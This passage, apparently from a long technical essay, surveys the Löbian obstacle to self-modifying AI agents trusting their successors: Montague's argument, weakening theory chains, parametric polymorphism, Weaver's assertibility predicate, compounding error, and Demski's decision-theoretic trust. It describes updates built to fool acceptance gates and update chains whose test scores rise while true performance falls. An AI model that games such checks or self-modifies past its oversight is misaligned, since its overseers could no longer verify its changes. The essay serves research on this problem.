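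Goals with a deadline are easier. Suppose the agent models its world as a computation, and its goal is that none of the first million steps deletes the log. Then γ(a) is a checkable fact, and an agent with general trust in checkable facts can prove line 2 for all actions together. But that agent must give up instantiation, the rule for applying general beliefs to particular cases.

Without a deadline, line 2 leads to a contradiction for the action "search for a proof that this action never leads to the deletion of the log, and delete the log if you find one". This action is safe exactly when the search finds no proof that it is safe. If B describes that search, γ(a) is equivalent to ¬Bγ(a), and Montague's argument applies. A consistent successor will never take this action, but the agent cannot prove that.

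### Why a fully trusted successor must be weaker

Montague's argument also works for successors that reason differently from the agent. Let Sφ mean "the successor believes φ", and suppose that whenever the agent proves φ, it can also prove Sφ. Let X be the sentence "the successor does not believe this sentence". If the agent trusts the successor completely, it proves ¬SX as in Montague's proof, and therefore X. It can then also prove SX, which contradicts ¬SX. The argument uses no closure rule for the successor's beliefs, so designing a successor without aggregation or introspection does not avoid the contradiction. The agent can trust a successor completely without contradiction only if it can prove some sentence but cannot prove that the successor believes it.

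The simplest way for an agent to trust its successors is to make each one weaker than its predecessor. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, let T₁ add the axioms "if T₀ proves φ, then φ", let T₂ do the same for T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₅ can trust a successor that uses T₄. After five generations the chain reaches T₀, and an agent that uses T₀ cannot trust a successor as strong as itself. Starting with a theory that contains every Tₙ doesn't help much, because the first successor must use some particular Tₙ, and the chain then reaches T₀ after n more generations.

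Each generation also loses the ability to prove some theorems. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones by a fixed rule, and every strategy eventually wins. Peano arithmetic proves this for each particular hydra, but it does not prove the general statement that it holds for all hydras. T₁ does. An agent that uses T₁ could rely on the general statement in a plan and then build a successor that cannot prove it.

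One could avoid running out of theories by numbering them in the other direction, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on without end. All these theories have the same form, so raising every index by one turns a proof of 0 = 1 in T₀ into a proof of 0 = 1 in T₁. T₀ can prove this. Because T₀ trusts T₁, it also proves that T₁ is consistent, so it proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

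Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the endless chain by having Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard axioms of set theory. If ZF is consistent, each theory can prove by calculation that this condition holds for any given n, but it cannot prove that the condition holds for every n, so it can no longer raise the indices in every proof. The theories are then consistent, and none is weaker than Peano arithmetic. But T₀ can still prove that the old contradiction would return if the condition held for every n. T₀ therefore proves that the condition fails for some n, and so that ZF is inconsistent. An agent would have to accept this false theorem to trust its successor.

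### Parametric polymorphism

Their other workaround, parametric polymorphism, uses a single theory for every generation. The theory contains a symbol k for a whole number that it knows almost nothing about. Its axioms about itself have the form

k > 0 → (Bφ → φ⁻),

where φ⁻ is φ with k − 1 in place of k. If φ does not mention k, this is ordinary reflection under the condition that k is positive. The theory cannot prove that k is positive, so it does not have full reflection.

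The theory is consistent because its axioms are true for every value of k, which we can prove by induction. When k is 0, the new axioms are true because their condition fails. If they are all true when k is n, then every theorem φ is true when k is n, so φ⁻ is true when k is n + 1. The new axioms are therefore also true when k is n + 1.

The agent uses k as its planning horizon and approves an action if it can prove that the world will stay safe for the next k steps. A successor built at the first step acts only after proving the same about its own action. From that proof, the agent can conclude only that the world will be safe for k − 1 steps after the successor takes over. Adding the first step gives the k steps that the agent had to prove safe. If k is 0, the agent has nothing to prove.

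Every generation can therefore approve the next one without losing any axioms. But the agent never proves that its plan is safe for a million steps, or even for one, because for all it knows k is 0. People studying the theory from outside can see that k may be as large as they like. It is hard to say what the agent believes about the world when it believes something about k.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

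Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, changes the rule for acting instead. Consider a machine that may perform an action once it has established a sentence A. In four situations, it seems entitled to act but cannot:

- An assistant that uses the same axioms reports that it has proved A. The machine knows that A is provable, but it has to check the whole proof before it can conclude A.
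- The machine has a short proof that A is provable, but the proof of A itself is too long to write out.
- A is a general statement. The machine can prove that each case of it is provable, but cannot prove the statement.
- The machine proves "either A is true or A is provable".

Weaver adds a predicate □ to arithmetic, where □A means that A is assertible, that is, that there is a perfect justification for asserting it. The predicate obeys aggregation and distribution, and a general statement is assertible exactly when every case of it is assertible. Weaver also assumes A → □A for every A, which he calls capture. Capture gives necessitation and positive introspection, so the predicate obeys all six closure rules. Weaver leaves out reflection, □A → A, and uses intuitionistic logic for sentences that contain □.

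The logic has to change because of the sentence L, "this sentence is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by capture, contradicting L, so the system refutes L and proves □¬L. With the law of excluded middle, either □L or ¬□L would hold. If □L held, aggregation would make the contradiction L ∧ ¬L assertible. ¬□L is equivalent to L, which the system has refuted. The system would therefore prove □(0 = 1). Without excluded middle, it proves only that 0 = 1 is assertible if L is.

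Weaver's main theorem is that the system proves, as a single statement, that all its theorems are assertible. The system has an extra axiom that the main axioms are assertible, and by aggregation and distribution every step of a proof leads from assertible sentences to assertible ones. The system also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Weaver then lets the machine act on □A whenever it may act on A, which resolves all four situations. In the last one, for example, "A is true or A is provable" implies □A because each disjunct implies it.

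The assertibility predicate gives the system no more self-trust than ordinary provability does. Löb's theorem applies to it, so the system proves □A → A only if it proves A. It cannot prove that 0 = 1 is not assertible. The trust comes from the new rule for acting, which the machine's designers have to justify. Weaver shows that if the original axioms are true, no false arithmetical sentence is provably assertible. But if they are merely consistent, the rule can be disastrous. Weaver's example starts from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". The resulting system is consistent but proves □(0 = 1). By monotonicity every sentence is then assertible, so the rule lets the machine do anything.

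The rule works for an assistant that only proves theorems. For successors that act, Weaver weakens the standard of proof. The first agent has to prove only that its action makes □□…□G true, where G means that the goal is reached and the number of boxes is κ₁. Its successor's standard has κ₂ boxes, with κ₁ = κ₂ + 1. Anything the successor proves is assertible, which adds one box, so the successor's proof exactly meets the first agent's standard. In an endless chain of successors, κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … must decrease forever, which is impossible for ordinary natural numbers. Weaver's theory is still consistent, because any finite part of it needs only finitely many of these numbers. He suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number" and doubts that the problem has a standard solution.

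### What it takes to use a successor's conclusions

Suppose an agent does have a successor it can trust, for instance one with a weaker theory. Which closure rules does the agent need to get from a report, B(Sφ), to Bφ, and so benefit from the successor's work?

If the agent can prove Sφ → φ, monotonicity gives B(Sφ) → Bφ, so the agent believes φ whenever it believes that its successor does. Congruence is too weak to give this, because it takes the agent from "the successor believes φ" to the equivalent "the successor believes φ, and φ is true", but not from there to φ alone.

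More often the agent's trust rests on evidence, such as the successor's record. Then Sφ → φ is not a theorem, and the agent has two separate beliefs, B(Sφ) and B(Sφ → φ). It needs aggregation to combine them into B(Sφ ∧ (Sφ → φ)), from which monotonicity gives B(φ). Without aggregation, an agent may believe that its successor says the bridge is safe, and that the bridge is safe if the successor says so, without believing that the bridge is safe.

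The longer the chain of successors, the more it matters whether their reliability is a theorem or a contingent belief. Suppose the agent believes S₁S₂…Sₙφ, which means that its first successor believes that the second believes, and so on down to the last, which believes φ. If each successor's reliability is a theorem, the agent can prove that S₁S₂…Sₙφ implies S₂…Sₙφ, that this implies S₃…Sₙφ, and so on down to φ. It then needs monotonicity only once to believe φ, however long the chain is. If each successor's reliability is a contingent belief, the agent has to combine n such beliefs with its belief in S₁S₂…Sₙφ, which takes n uses of aggregation.

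### How errors add up

Aggregation lets an agent that believes each successor is reliable conclude that the whole chain is reliable, but that conclusion may not deserve belief. Suppose an agent plans a chain of 1,000 successors, each with a 99.9% chance of being reliable. A single failure spoils the chain because a faulty successor designs all the later ones. The chance of at least one failure is at most 1,000 × 0.001 = 1, so the guaranteed minimum chance that the whole chain is reliable is zero.

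| Chance that a given successor fails | Guaranteed chance that all 1,000 are reliable | The same chance if failures are independent | Longest chain with a guaranteed chance of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 | About 37% | 50 successors |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | Just over 99.9% | 50,000 successors |

The worst case occurs if exactly one of the 1,000 successors is certain to fail and each is equally likely to be the one, as in the lottery paradox. At the other extreme, all 1,000 might share a possible flaw, so that either all fail or none do. The chain would then be as reliable as a single successor, at 99.9%. Near-identical copies may be closer to this case. For short chains, assuming that failures are independent makes little difference, since it only raises the 50 successors in the table to 51.

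As with the earlier 100-step plan, aggregation would still make the agent believe that the whole chain is reliable. A 95% guarantee that a chain of a billion modifications contains no failures requires a failure rate of at most one in 20 billion per step. Supporters of research on the Löbian obstacle doubt that anything except formal proof could give that much confidence.

Tests allow errors to build up in a different way. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study automatic gates that accept or reject each proposed update to a program. They prove that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. Their counterexample is an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if accepted and well if rejected. Gates that use randomness fail too, even if they are allowed to err up to a third of the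 time. A proof-based agent avoids bad updates by rejecting any it cannot prove safe, including some that are safe.

If there are finitely many candidate updates and each test has a time limit, a gate can test them all and will find any that improves the test score. But Moser and colleagues construct a chain of updates in which the test score rises every time while the true score falls. The construction involves no chance, so estimating the failure rate more carefully would not help.

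### Would a reasoner change its own closure rules?

A threshold reasoner has good reason not to give its beliefs to a successor whose beliefs obey aggregation. In the 100-ticket lottery, such a successor would come to believe a contradiction and, by monotonicity, everything else.

The reasoner can trust an aggregating successor if it believes K, the conjunction of all the premises it gives the successor. Everything the successor derives follows from K, so by monotonicity the reasoner believes it too. The successor can combine its beliefs freely, and the chance that they are all true is still at least 0.95. But this limits what the successor can believe. For example, it could start from "tickets 1 to 5 will lose" and "exactly one ticket will win", but could not add that ticket 6 will lose.

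Reasoners whose beliefs are the theorems of a single theory face a different choice. An MNP4 reasoner, which has monotonicity and introspection but no aggregation, can prove that it does not believe 0 = 1. The reasoner could not prove even this about a successor with all three rules. But it could prove that a KD successor, which has monotonicity and aggregation but no introspection, never believes both φ and ¬φ, which it cannot prove about itself. So a reasoner that cares most about provable consistency has a reason to replace MNP4 with KD, and no reason to change back. It would still not fully trust the KD successor, which believes everything the reasoner can prove.

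A reasoner may also keep a bad rule because following the rule prevents it from detecting the rule's faults. A threshold reasoner that tracks its probabilities can calculate that aggregation would lead it to approve chains that will probably fail. But a reasoner that already uses aggregation and keeps no probabilities believes the conjunction of any list of its beliefs, so it concludes that the list contains no mistakes. Reflective stability alone is therefore weak evidence that a set of closure rules is good.

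### Trust as having no wish to interfere

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues drop the requirement of proof. They define one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its later selves. The agents choose whatever has the highest expected utility, so they don't need a rule that lets them infer that a claim is true because a successor believes it.

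The usual ways of maximizing utility do not tile. Suppose Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $100 if the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that pays after heads gains $45 on average. An ordinary agent would refuse after seeing heads, so before the toss it would want to modify itself to pay. Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this conflict by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

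Dai's second version of the theory, UDT 1.1, chooses one policy for all situations. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that the results of a policy depend only on the behaviour it produces. Any self-modification then has the same value as a policy that produces the same behaviour without self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They find this theorem unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once and has no later decisions to trust.

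UDT 1.0 chooses each action separately, which can cause coordination problems. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red too, though it would have done better to modify itself to press green both times. A second theorem assumes that such problems do not arise, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

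In Demski and colleagues' third theorem, the agent knows only that its later action will be whatever its decision rule recommends. This respects the Vingean principle, but the theorem needs other strong assumptions. Each self-modification can change the agent's response to only one observation. The agent must also expect its later choice to be worth at least as much as the best available option, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. So the theorem assumes a good deal of self-trust. It also requires the agent to have expectations about its own expectations, and Christiano's function, which could make sense of them, is not computable.

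Demski and colleagues hope to replace these idealised probabilities with a form of logical induction. One difficulty is that a logical inductor's early probabilities are almost arbitrary, so an agent should not bind itself to plans based on them. Another is that an agent's complete state of belief is too large for the agent to have assigned it a probability. They also consider extra conditions, including a probabilistic form of instantiation proposed by Martín Soto, under which an agent should believe each instance of a general claim at least as strongly as the claim itself.

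Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, in which any action might disrupt the agent's computation, whereas the first paper had a separate class of self-modifying actions that always work. *Tiling Without Omniscience* lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choices. The agent may then overrate self-modification, but by no more than the original error, and under further conditions the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. The agent could still occasionally make a large mistake, and one may be enough to ruin a chain of successors.

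### Does the obstacle matter?

In the tiling model, the agent requires a proof that each modification is safe, and this requirement leads to the obstacle.

Another proposal is to let the agent approve any successor that acts only on proofs in the theory T and builds only successors with the same restriction. The agent then never has to prove that T's theorems are true, because its designers have already decided to rely on T. This works for copies, but no successor can adopt a better theory, and if the designers were wrong about T, no later generation can correct the mistake.

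A deeper criticism is that the tiling model defines trust badly. People rarely prove that a colleague's conclusions are true before delegating work, and an agent willing to act on its own future proofs loses nothing by letting an exact copy act on them. *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski's call for people to work on tiling, therefore asks when an agent would choose to modify its successor. A commenter on that post gives up on the Löbian approach because probabilistic results may be strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions".

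This criticism succeeds against the claim that Löb's theorem rules out rational delegation. But "no worse than me" is a weaker assurance than "safe", because an agent with a mistaken picture of the world may accept a successor that shares its mistake. Comparing the two is also harder when the successor reasons in a new way. In *Abram Demski*, an outline of research at the training programme MATS, Demski holds that there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how one agent can trust another.

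Practical researchers often avoid the problem by limiting what they try to guarantee. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Löbian obstacle in a discussion of self-improving AI, and settles for approximate trust in successors, judged by their behaviour over a bounded period of simulation. The mathematics supports this choice, because facts about a bounded period are the ones a reasoner can trust itself about in general. But the guarantee ends with the simulation, so a successor that behaves well throughout may still delete the log one step later.
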